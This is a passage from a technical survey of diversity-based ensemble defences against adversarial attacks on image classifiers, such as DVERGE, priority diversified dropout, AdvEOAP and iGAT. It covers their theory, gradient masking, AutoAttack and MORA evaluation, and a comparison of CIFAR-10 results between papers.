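| Perpendicular gradients, 8 networks | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| Perpendicular gradients, 16 networks | 96.6% | 72.1% | 64.6% | 58.4% |
| Perpendicular gradients, 16 networks with shared layers | 99.7% | 50.8% | 50.3% | 50.2% |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| Upper bound | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

Sixteen separate networks learned every cue at least partly, but when they shared layers, they learned only the digit. DivDis did nearly as well as the separate networks using four heads that shared every layer except the last. When Lee and colleagues doubled the width and height of the collages, 16 separate networks with perpendicular gradients learned only the digit, while DivDis did about as well as before. In a larger image, gradients can differ in more directions while the networks still rely on the same cue.

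Pagliardini and colleagues make the same criticism. On images that combine two digits, they found no setting at which two members with perpendicular gradients learned both cues without losing accuracy. However, both tests behind this criticism come from developers of competing methods, and two members may be too few. Teney and colleagues used up to 96 members, and with 96 their method did better than DivDis on the original collages.

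### How DVERGE separates weaknesses

A second cue helps against attacks only if the attacker cannot exploit both cues with the same change. DVERGE, the method by Yang and colleagues mentioned earlier with GAL, identifies the features an attacker could use to fool each member and trains the other members not to share them. It builds on earlier evidence that images contain "non-robust" features, which help to predict the class but can be reversed by a barely visible change. Separately trained networks tend to learn the same non-robust features.

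To isolate such features, DVERGE takes a source image $x_s$, say a dog, and a target image $x$, say a ship. It then searches near the dog for an image that produces the ship's features in layer $l$ of member $i$:

$$x'_i = \arg\min_{z}\, \big\|f_i^{\,l}(z) - f_i^{\,l}(x)\big\|^2 \quad \text{with} \quad \|z - x_s\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The result still looks like a dog, but member $i$ will probably classify it as a ship. If another member does too, the two share a weakness. Yang and colleagues measure the diversity of two members by each one's loss on images altered for the other, with "ship" as the label. A high loss means that the members do not share the weakness.

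Training members to increase this loss directly could push it up forever. DVERGE instead trains each member to give the altered images their original label, "dog":

$$\min_{f_i} \sum_{j \ne i} \ell\big(f_i(x'_j),\, y_s\big)$$

This loss has a lower limit of zero. Unaltered images no longer appear in it, because the altered dog is close enough to the original for the member to learn from it. The full procedure is:

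1. Train all members in the ordinary way.
2. At the start of each pass through the data, pick one layer at random.
3. For each batch, draw a second batch as source images and use ten steps of projected gradient descent to make a set of altered images for every member.
4. Update each member once on the altered images made for all the others.

With three members, DVERGE trains the first on images that fool the second and third, the second on images that fool the first and third, and the third on images that fool the first two. The next batch repeats this with the updated members, so the fooling images change as the members do. In adversarial training, by contrast, a model learns from attacks on itself and has to give up the features those attacks exploit. A DVERGE member can keep a fragile feature as long as the others do not depend on it, so it should lose less accuracy on unaltered images.

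### DVERGE's original results

Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-20 members on CIFAR-10 and attacked each one by changing pixels by up to 0.03. Only 3–6% of the attacks that fooled one member of a three-member DVERGE ensemble also fooled another, compared with 60–70% when the members were trained with adaptive diversity promoting.

The next table shows accuracy for whole ensembles. In the black-box column, an image counts as correct only if the target withstood all 30 attacks made on that image with ordinary ensembles as substitutes. The white-box attacks used 50 steps of projected gradient descent from five random starts.

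| Training and number of members | Unaltered | Black-box, $\epsilon = 0.03$ | White-box, $\epsilon = 0.01$ | White-box, $\epsilon = 0.03$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 3 | 93.9% | 0% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Adaptive diversity promoting, 3 | 92.8% | 0% | 9.3% | 0% |
| GAL, 3 | 88.3% | 39.8% | 9.3% | 0% |
| DVERGE, 3 | 91.3% | 51.0% | 37.4% | 2.2% |
| DVERGE, 8 | 91.1% | 65.0% | 56.5% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training, 8 | 79.4% | 74.9% | 70.9% | 48.9% |
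| DVERGE and adversarial training, 8 | 85.0% | 76.8% | 72.3% | 40.8% |

DVERGE was the most robust of the methods without adversarial training, and it improved with more members. Larger white-box attacks still defeated it easily, as one would expect if every member keeps some weakness and the attacker can see them all. With eight members, DVERGE combined with adversarial training was 5.6 points more accurate on unaltered images than adversarial training alone, but 8.1 points less accurate under the larger white-box attack.

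The black-box results also depended on how the attacker trained the substitute models. When the attacker also used DVERGE, accuracy at $\epsilon = 0.03$ fell from 51.0% to 23.8% for three members and from 65.0% to 32.0% for eight. This may be because separate DVERGE ensembles develop similar sets of weaknesses, or because a diverse substitute produces attacks that transfer better.

Low transfer of attacks between members explains only part of DVERGE's robustness. Attacks transferred less when Yang and colleagues always altered images using the network's final output than when they used early layers. But the ensemble's accuracy under black-box attacks was 37.3%, compared with 50.7% for an early layer, because using early layers made each member harder to fool by itself. Picking layers at random gave some of both benefits.

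The size of the alterations, $\epsilon$, must also be chosen carefully. For three members, raising it from 0.03 to 0.07 during training reduced transfer from 8–10% to 3–6%, but also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 1.5 points. With five members and the larger value, most pairs became more distinct, but 79% of the attacks on one member also fooled one of the others. Yang and colleagues do not explain this exception. Training three members this way took 10.5 hours, compared with one hour for independent training and 11.5 hours for adversarial training.

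### Dropout by strength of activation

Priority diversified dropout (PDD) steers members towards different high-level features without searching for their weaknesses. Ordinary dropout sets a random selection of a network's features to zero at each training step, so the network cannot depend too much on any of them. In *Adversarial Defence by Diversified Simultaneous Training of Deep Ensembles*, Huang, Ke and colleagues (2021) use PDD to make the selection depend on how active each feature is, favouring a different range of activity in each member.

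PDD pools the last-layer features of all members and divides the range of their values into intervals, ten of them for three members. It finds the three intervals that contain the most features and assigns one to each member as its priority. A member keeps a feature in its priority interval with a probability of 0.9. For any other interval, the probability is

$$0.1\,\Big(1 - \frac{N}{C}\Big)$$

where $N$ is the number of the member's features in that interval and $C$ is the number it has altogether. With 128 of 512 features in an interval, each survives with a probability of 0.075. One member might therefore learn mainly from its strongly active features and another from its weakly active ones.

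Activity is only a rough guide to what a feature represents, because a member could double all its features and halve the weights of its last layer without changing its predictions. Huang and colleagues measure diversity by the gap between members' average activity, relative to the spread of that activity. Such rescaling would change this measure too. They also offer heat maps as evidence. In a photograph of a meatloaf, the maps for PDD members highlighted places that were further apart than those for members of other ensembles, but this is a single photograph.

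The full method also penalizes the cosines between the members' loss gradients, in a similar way to GAL. The table shows results for three ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100. JSMA is an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels.

| Training | Projected gradient descent, 10 steps, $\epsilon = 0.02$ | JSMA |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.9% | 13.5% |
| Adaptive diversity promoting | 10.9% | 26.7% |
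| Gradient penalty only | 2.5% | 18.4% |
| PDD only | 22.4% | 34.7% |
| PDD and gradient penalty | 29.9% | 45.7% |

PDD accounted for most of the improvement, and the gradient penalty helped mainly in combination with it. The penalty also slowed training much more than PDD did. One pass through the data took 54 seconds with independent training, 93 with PDD and 703 with the gradient penalty. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-100 images fell only from 80.3% to 79.8%, but on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes, it fell from 67.4% to 64.7%.

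In a black-box test where attackers used substitute models trained with the same defence, a five-member ensemble correctly classified 87.4% of attacked CIFAR-100 images at $\epsilon = 0.01$. This is higher than the three-member ensemble's accuracy on unaltered images, so the test may have included only images that the ensemble classified correctly before the attack.

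## How the kinds of diversity combine, and how the methods fare under strong attacks

Some methods combine two kinds of diversity. Huang and colleagues, for example, add a gradient penalty to priority diversified dropout. Guo and colleagues derive a formula for how differences in predictions and in gradients jointly affect an ensemble's loss under attack, and base a new training method on it. They also compare eight training methods under stronger attacks than many of the original papers used.

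### Why exact diversity under attack is hard to compute

Without an attack, the ambiguity decomposition needs only the members' predictions for one input. Under attack, each member has its own worst nearby input, and so does the ensemble. Guo and colleagues define diversity as the average of the members' worst losses minus the ensemble's worst loss:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\big(f_m(x+\delta)-y\big)^2 \;-\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\big(\bar f(x+\delta)-y\big)^2$$

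They prove that computing this number exactly is NP-hard, even for two networks with ReLU activations. This means the problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and no known efficient method always solves it.

The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a pair of networks. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list, where a condition looks like "A or B or not C". Each variable becomes an input that starts at 0, which an attacker can raise to $\epsilon$ (true) or lower to $-\epsilon$ (false). The network takes the maximum within each condition, because one true part is enough, then the minimum over all conditions, because every condition must hold. ReLU layers can compute both, since $\max(a,b) = b + \max(a-b, 0)$. The output $g$ can reach $\epsilon$ only if the puzzle has a solution.

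The two members use this output and one extra input $x_0$:

$$f_1 = \min(g, x_0), \qquad f_2 = \min(g, -x_0)$$

The target is −1, and the attacker can change each input by up to 0.1. If the 3-SAT puzzle has a solution, the attacker can raise either member's output to 0.1, for a loss of 1.21. But raising $x_0$ for one member lowers $-x_0$ for the other, so their average never exceeds 0. The ensemble's worst loss is therefore 1, and the diversity is 0.21. If the puzzle has no solution, neither member's output can exceed 0, and the diversity is 0. A method that computed the diversity quickly in every case could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT quickly.

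The difficulty comes from finding the worst attack, not from comparing the members, since an earlier step of the proof shows that computing the worst-case loss of even a single ReLU network is NP-hard. The theorem concerns exact answers for the hardest cases, so it does not rule out useful approximations for ordinary networks.

### Three kinds of diversity in one formula

The approximation that Guo and colleagues choose is the one behind GAL and GPMR: near the image, each member is roughly linear. The worst attack on a linear model pushes its output further in the direction in which it is already wrong, which gives a squared loss of

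$$\big(|f(x)-y| + \epsilon\,\|\nabla f(x)\|\big)^2$$

If the attacker's limit applies to the Euclidean length of the change, $\|\nabla f\|$ is the Euclidean length of the gradient. If the limit applies to each pixel, $\|\nabla f\|$ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

Let $e_m$ be the size of member $m$'s error before the attack and $g_m$ the length of its gradient. Let $\bar e$ and $\bar g$ be the same quantities for the averaged model. Expanding the square gives $e^2 + 2\epsilon e g + \epsilon^2 g^2$, and subtracting the ensemble's loss from the members' average leaves three differences. The ensemble's loss under attack is therefore the members' average loss under attack minus

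$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (f_m-\bar f)^2}_{\text{prediction diversity}} + \underbrace{2\epsilon\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m e_m g_m - \bar e\,\bar g\Big)}_{\text{cross diversity}} + \underbrace{\epsilon^2\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m g_m^2 - \bar g^2\Big)}_{\text{gradient diversity}}$$

Prediction diversity is the familiar ambiguity and does not depend on the attack size $\epsilon$. Cross diversity grows in proportion to $\epsilon$, and gradient diversity in proportion to $\epsilon^2$. Suppose the target is 0, two members predict 3 and 1, and their gradients are perpendicular with length 1.

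| $\epsilon$ | Average member loss | Prediction diversity | Cross diversity | Gradient diversity | Ensemble loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.41 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.005 | 4.29 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1.17 | 0.5 | 7.33 |
| 10 | 145 | 1 | 11.7 | 50 | 82.3 |

The ensemble's advantage comes almost entirely from different predictions under the smallest attack and mostly from different gradients under the largest. Guo and colleagues measured prediction, gradient and cross diversity for small convolutional networks that separated two CIFAR-10 classes, with pixel changes of up to 8/255. Prediction diversity was generally the smallest of the three.

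Cross diversity can also be negative, which happens when the most accurate members are the most sensitive. Suppose one member is exactly right but has a gradient of length 2, while the other is wrong by 2 and has a gradient of zero. The ensemble then has an error of 1 and a gradient of length 1. At $\epsilon = 1$, prediction diversity and gradient diversity are both 1, but cross diversity is −2 and cancels them. Each member has a loss of 4 under attack, and so does the ensemble, so averaging does not reduce the loss.

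### Equal angles, unequal losses

Guo and colleagues use two pairs of linear models to show that the angle between gradients, which GAL and GPMR try to widen, does not by itself determine the ensemble's loss. The input is (1, 0), the target is 1, and the attacker can move the input a distance of up to 2.

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Members | $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - 3x_2$ | $1.23x_1 + 1.99x_2$ and $1.23x_1 - 1.99x_2$ |
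| Cosine between gradients | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Average member loss under attack | 24 | 24 |
| Prediction diversity | 0 | 0 |
| Cross diversity | 0 | 1.01 |
| Gradient diversity | 16 | 15.79 |
| Ensemble loss under attack | 8 | 7.20 |

In the first pair, both members predict exactly 1 before the attack. Their gradients have lengths of 1.41 and 3.16, so their losses are 8 and 40, which average 24. The mean of the two members is $x_1 - x_2$, whose gradient has length 1.41, so the ensemble's loss is 8.

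In the second pair, each member predicts 1.23, with a gradient of length 2.34 and a loss of 24. Their mean, $1.23x_1$, starts with an error of 0.23, but its gradient has a length of only 1.23, and the ensemble's loss is about 7.2.

A regulariser based on cosines would score the two pairs equally. One based on gradient diversity would favour the first pair, which has the higher ensemble loss. Only the sum of all the terms ranks the pairs correctly. The decomposition is exact here because the models are linear. The example shows that cosines are insufficient, but not how much relying on them would harm a real network, since the losses differ by only 10% and the attack is twice as long as the input. A similar example with cross-entropy gives ensemble losses of 2.50 and 2.37.

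Guo and colleagues also increased the number of small convolutional networks in an ensemble from two to twelve. The average cosine between the members' gradients and the average member loss hardly changed, but the ensemble's loss kept falling. This result is weaker evidence against methods such as GPMR, whose theory already allows for the number of members. If all gradients are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, their average has length 0.71 for two members and 0.29 for twelve, although the cosine is zero in both cases.

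Maximizing gradient diversity alone would not reliably make an ensemble robust. Doubling the length of every member's gradient quadruples the diversity without changing the angles between gradients, but it also makes every member easier to attack. A training method therefore also has to control the members' own losses.

### The decomposition for classifiers

For cross-entropy with two classes and averaged logits, the decomposition has two diversity terms instead of three. Let $\bar p$ be the probability that the ensemble gives the true class under attack. Gradient diversity is then

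$$\epsilon\,(1-\bar p)\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m g_m - \bar g\Big)$$

Cross diversity is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ensemble's prediction and each member's prediction, with every model evaluated at its own worst input. It includes the differences that count as prediction diversity under squared loss.

Suppose two members each give the true class a logit of 2, against a fixed logit of 0 for the other class, and their gradients are perpendicular with length 1. An attack with $\epsilon = 1$ on either member lowers its logit to 1, for a loss of 0.313. An attack of the same size on the ensemble lowers the average logit only to 1.29, for a loss of 0.243. Gradient diversity accounts for 0.063 of the 0.071 difference (computed before rounding), and cross diversity for 0.008. Because of the factor $1-\bar p$, gradient diversity helps most on images where the attacked ensemble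 is failing, and helps little on images it still classifies with near certainty, where the loss is already small.

Both decompositions, like GPMR's bound, leave out curvature. Guo and colleagues considered a second-order version, but the worst attack then depends on the roots of a high-order polynomial and has no simple formula.

### Making members give different wrong answers

Guo and colleagues derive a method from this called AdvEOAP, short for adversarial ensemble training with orthogonal adversarial predictions. It takes the two rewards in adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), which encourage members to spread probability over different wrong classes, and applies them to attacked images instead of unaltered ones.

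For every training image $x$, AdvEOAP runs ten steps of projected gradient descent against each member separately, producing an altered image $x'_m$ for member $m$. It then minimises

$$\sum_m \ell\big(f_m(x'_m), y\big) \;-\; \lambda\Big[H(\bar p') + \alpha\log\det(A^\top A)\Big]$$

The first sum is the ordinary adversarial training term. $H(\bar p')$ is the entropy of the members' average prediction on their altered images, and the columns of $A$ hold each member's normalised probabilities for the wrong classes.

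Members may give wrong answers on these images, but the ensemble can be right if their wrong answers differ. Suppose there are four classes and three members, and an attack leaves each member with a probability of 0.4 for the true class and 0.6 for one wrong class. If the wrong class is the same for all three, its average is 0.6 and the ensemble is wrong. If it is different for each member, every wrong class averages 0.2, and the true class wins with 0.4 even though every member is wrong.

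As with ADP, the members would ideally divide the wrong classes into separate, equal shares. This is impossible in the CIFAR-10 experiments because eight members cannot split nine wrong classes equally.

During training, each member receives an image altered specifically for it, whereas a real attacker has to submit one image to the whole ensemble. The members' wrong answers might differ during training but coincide under a real attack. In tests on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, Guo and colleagues found that attacks misled members into a wider range of classes when training included the regulariser.

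The regulariser adds very little computation. On CIFAR-10, one pass through the data took 125.5 seconds with it and 123.8 without it. Most of the computation comes from adversarial training, because the method has to attack every member throughout training.

### How misleading gradients flatter a defence

An attack can fail because the model is robust, or because of gradient masking, where the gradient no longer helps the attack find adversarial images. In that case, the image still has adversarial versions nearby, but the attack misses them and the test counts the image as robust.

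Multiplying a network's logits by 10 can have this effect. If the highest logit exceeds every other by at least 11, the gap becomes at least 110. The wrong classes' probabilities are then below $10^{-47}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy also becomes zero, so an attack that follows it leaves the input unchanged. But the multiplication doesn't change the network's prediction for any input, so the network is as easy to fool as before.

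Gradients can also cancel each other out, as they do at GPMR's optimum. Or they can change so quickly that the direction at one point is useless a short distance away, as probably happened when TRS used only its cosine penalty.

Averaging probabilities can also mask an ensemble's gradients. With two classes, a small change in a logit moves a member's probability about 4,300 times less when its logits differ by 10 than when they differ by 1. If an ensemble has two very confident members and one uncertain one, an attack on the average mainly changes the uncertain member's prediction. Even if that member's probability for the true class falls to zero, the average is still about 0.67. The confident members may be no harder to fool, but their softmax is so flat that the attack gets very little gradient from them.

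Weak tests make defences that mask gradients look better than defences that make the model stable. Using more attack steps, different loss functions and attacks that do not use gradients helps to expose the masking. If an iterated attack succeeds less often than a one-step attack, or a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one, the reported accuracy is probably too high.

### AutoAttack and MORA

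AutoAttack is a standard set of tests that Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). Its four attacks differ enough to catch several kinds of gradient masking. Two are versions of AutoPGD, a form of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. One uses the cross-entropy and the other uses a ratio of logit differences, which stays the same if a network multiplies all its logits by 10. The third attack searches for the nearest decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, changes parts of the image at random and keeps the changes that help the attack, so it needs no gradients. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

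*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. Fixed settings matter because researchers who set the strength of their own tests can make them weak, even unintentionally. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack is also the standard tool used by RobustBench, a public ranking of defences.

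Attacks stronger than AutoAttack can lower measured accuracy further. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) added more attacks and reduced the accuracy of top-ranked CIFAR-10 models by at most 0.99 percentage points compared with AutoAttack. This suggests that AutoAttack measures the robustness of those models fairly accurately, but it may be less accurate for ensembles, which can mask gradients in ways that single networks cannot.

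An ensemble can pass an ordinary attack because its confident members hide their gradients. Such an ensemble is less likely to pass MORA, a test from 2022 that examines the members' separate outputs as well as their average, and concentrates on the members whose failure would most change the ensemble's answer.

### Eight methods on CIFAR-10

Guo and colleagues trained eight ResNet-20 members with each method and let attacks change each pixel by up to 0.03. The table gives accuracy under attack, averaged over 50 runs, with projected gradient descent (PGD) taking 40 steps. iGAT-ADP is ADP with additional adversarial training, and PDD is the dropout method of Huang and colleagues.

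| Method | Adversarial training | One step | PGD | AutoPGD | MORA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAL | No | 12.4% | 0% | 0% | 0.0% | 0% |
| ADP | No | 23.1% | 0% | 0% | 0.0% | 0% |
| PDD | Unclear | 23.8% | 17.4% | 5.6% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| DVERGE | On other members' weaknesses | 28.5% | 4.7% | 2.2% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| iGAT-ADP | Yes | 20.0% | 13.7% | 17.3% | 12.4% | 12.1% |
| TRS | Yes | 39.4% | 37.3% | 36.7% | 32.8% | 32.6% |
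| ADP with adversarial training | Yes | 55.5% | 46.6% | 44.2% | 42.9% | 42.2% |
| AdvEOAP | Yes | 55.7% | 52.9% | 52.0% | 48.3% | 47.9% |

The labels for adversarial training follow the paper, which lists PDD as non-adversarial but treats it as adversarial when comparing training times. The original version of TRS uses a procedure related to adversarial training, but it searches for large gradients instead of misclassified images.

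The effect of adversarial training is clearest in ADP, whose accuracy under AutoAttack is zero without it and 42.2% with it. GAL's gradient penalty and DVERGE's exchange of weaknesses also provide almost no protection against AutoAttack. In its original tests, DVERGE was also weak against white-box attacks of this size, but it did much better against attacks generated on substitute models. AutoAttack doesn't include attacks of that kind, since even Square Attack queries the ensemble itself.

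Ranking the methods by their one-step results would be misleading. ADP had higher accuracy than iGAT-ADP under one step, 23.1% against 20.0%, but dropped to zero under the longer attacks. On MNIST, DVERGE's accuracy fell from 74.9% under one step to 37.5% under ten, 5.8% under forty, and zero under AutoAttack. iGAT-ADP's accuracy fell from 79.8% under forty steps to 48.6% under AutoAttack, while AdvEOAP's fell only from 95.5% to 94.1%.

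On CIFAR-10, accuracy under MORA is within 1.2 points of accuracy under AutoAttack for every method except PDD. PDD's accuracy was 9.5% under MORA and 1.0% under AutoAttack, so MORA is not always the stronger attack, even though it was designed for ensembles.

Guo and colleagues also ran five tests that vary the attack to get around misleading gradients, for example by leaving out a member or randomly rotating images. AdvEOAP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 42.0% to 53.4%, compared with 40.8% to 53.4% for ADP with adversarial training. On Fashion-MNIST, ADP with adversarial training was slightly ahead of AdvEOAP in two tests and level with it in one. AdvEOAP's advantage is therefore less consistent across these tests than under AutoAttack. Its lowest CIFAR-10 accuracy, 42.0%, is also below its AutoAttack score, so AutoAttack was not always the hardest test.

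Guo and colleagues cite GPMR but do not include it in their experiments. GPMR's original tests used iterated attacks of only ten steps, so they do not show how much accuracy it would keep under AutoAttack. The comparison also has no column for unaltered images, so it does not show how much accuracy the more robust methods lose on them.

### How much the diversity term adds

AdvEOAP combines adversarial training with a diversity term. Removing the diversity term lowered accuracy under AutoPGD on CIFAR-10 from 52.0% to 50.8%, and accuracy on MNIST from 94.9% to 93.5%. The effect is larger than the variation between runs, but small compared with the gap between the methods with and without adversarial training.

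The same experiment suggests that AdvEOAP's diversity term accounts for little of its lead over ADP. Under AutoPGD, AdvEOAP is 7.8 points more accurate than ADP with adversarial training, and still 6.6 points more accurate without its diversity term. Guo and colleagues attribute the lead to measuring diversity on attacked instead of unaltered images, but this explains at most a small part of it unless ADP's diversity term reduces accuracy. It might, since it lowers members' confidence on unaltered images. Alternatively, the two methods may use different mixtures of unaltered and attacked images. Training ADP adversarially without its diversity term would distinguish these explanations, but the paper does not include that test.

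In an earlier experiment by Yang and colleagues, eight ResNet-20 members with adversarial training and no diversity term had 48.9% accuracy under fifty steps of projected gradient descent. AdvEOAP had 52.9% under forty steps at the same pixel limit. The gap is consistent with diversity adding only a few percentage points, but it could have other causes because the attacks and training procedures differ.

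Combining kinds of diversity helped more in one test outside image classification. *AdROD* (2026) defends object detectors for self-driving cars, using a network that generates the weights of the ensemble members. When stop signs were attacked, diversity in weights and diversity in function each improved robustness, but strong protection required both.

The strongest CIFAR-10 defences use larger single networks. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* lists a 2023 model, a 70-layer Wide ResNet-70-16, with 71.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, or about 0.031 per pixel. AdvEOAP reached only 47.9%, but it used eight ResNet-20s, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of ensembling.

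### What Deng and Mu prove about two networks

In *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, Deng and Mu (2023) ask why two robust networks should do better than one.

 

Their theorem concerns pairs of training examples that are close together but belong to different classes. Adversarial training makes a network's output change slowly as its input changes, so a network that classifies one example in such a pair correctly tends to wrongly give the other the same class.

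Suppose a photo of a cat closely resembles a photo of a dog. One network favours "cat", giving it a probability of 0.8 for the cat photo and 0.6 for the dog photo, so it gets only the cat right. Another favours "dog", giving it 0.8 for the dog photo and 0.6 for the cat photo. Averaging their probabilities gives the correct class 0.6 for both photos. If both networks favoured "cat", averaging would not help. If each network is equally likely to favour either class, independently of the other, a single network gets 50% of such examples right on average and the ensemble gets 75%.

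Deng and Mu prove that an ensemble of two networks has a lower expected error than one network on these pairs, whether it averages the probabilities or takes the higher one for each class. The proof assumes that the loss has limited curvature and that each network shows the pattern in the example, a high-confidence correct answer next to a lower-confidence mistake, at least 42.5% of the time. It also assumes that the remaining classes receive little probability.

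The theorem covers only simple, fully connected networks and ensembles of two, as Deng and Mu acknowledge. It compares an ensemble with a single network and does not compare an ensemble trained for diversity with an ordinary ensemble. It therefore supports combining robust networks but provides little evidence for any particular diversity regulariser.

### How iGAT distributes attacked images

The training method in the same paper, interactive global adversarial training (iGAT), improves an existing ensemble. It attacks the ensemble as a whole and assigns each altered image to one member for further training. Members that give the true class a higher probability are more likely to receive the image. With eight members, the top-ranked member receives it 50.2% of the time and the next 25.1%, with the share halving at each rank. Members thus specialise in the attacked images that they already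 handle relatively well.

When the ensemble is wrong, a second term penalises the highest probability that any member gives to any class. This is meant to correct the worst mistake. As published, however, the formula includes the true class, so it can also penalise a member that is confidently right when the other members make the ensemble wrong.

Deng and Mu applied iGAT to four kinds of ensemble, each with eight ResNet-20 members. CLDL compares the predictions and gradients of its members. SoE uses the most confident member for each image. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 when the members' probabilities are averaged.

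| Starting method | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, with iGAT | CIFAR-100, before | CIFAR-100, with iGAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 35.5% | 40.4% | 17.4% | 17.9% |
| DVERGE | 39.2% | 39.5% | 17.3% | 18.6% |
| SoE | 32.7% | 34.5% | 15.9% | 16.2% |
| CLDL | 37.0% | 37.1% | 15.5% | 14.4% |

ADP gained 4.8 points on CIFAR-10, but most of the other gains were below two points, and CLDL became less robust on CIFAR-100. The paper's headline improvement of "up to 17%" is relative. Under projected gradient descent, ADP's accuracy rose from 39.6% to 46.3%, a gain of about 7 percentage points.

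Assigning the attacked images to members at random raised ADP's accuracy from 39.6% to 42.6% in the same test, so nearly half of the gain did not depend on matching images to members. Giving each image preferentially to the weakest member gave an accuracy of 41.3%. Without the second term, it was 42.3%.

### Why the two papers disagree

iGAT-ADP scored 40.4% under AutoAttack in Deng and Mu's experiments and 12.1% in those of Guo and colleagues. Both used eight ResNet-20 members and nearly the same pixel limit, 0.031 and 0.03. Other methods differ by similar amounts:

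| Method | Deng and Mu | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GAL | 36.8% | 0% |
| ADP | 35.5% | 0%, or 42.2% with adversarial training |
| DVERGE | 39.2% | 1.7% |
| TRS | 9.1% | 32.6% |
| iGAT-ADP | 40.4% | 12.1% |

Adversarial training probably explains the figures in the first three rows. Deng and Mu's DVERGE ensemble had 85.1% accuracy on unaltered images and 41.4% under projected gradient descent, almost the same as the 85.0% and 40.8% that Yang and colleagues reported for eight members trained with both DVERGE and adversarial training. For DVERGE without adversarial training, Yang and colleagues reported 91.1% and 10.7%. The GAL and ADP ensembles in Deng and Mu's table also have the lower ordinary accuracy and higher robustness typical of adversarial training.

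The same explanation may apply to iGAT. It divides the attacked images among the members, so each member of an eight-member ensemble receives about an eighth of them on average. That may be enough to refine an ensemble that is already robust but too little to make an ordinary one robust. Guo and colleagues describe iGAT-ADP as an extension of the adversarially trained version of ADP, yet it scored 30 points below that version in their table. One possible explanation is that iGAT-ADP started from an ordinary ADP ensemble.

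The settings may differ as well. Deng and Mu gave iGAT's two added terms weights of 5 and 10, while Guo and colleagues list weights of 2 and 0.5 and do not discuss the discrepancy. The weights they list may be for ADP's own terms, which usually have those values. Until someone trains both methods from the same starting ensemble, the 12.1% is weak evidence that AdvEOAP is better than iGAT.
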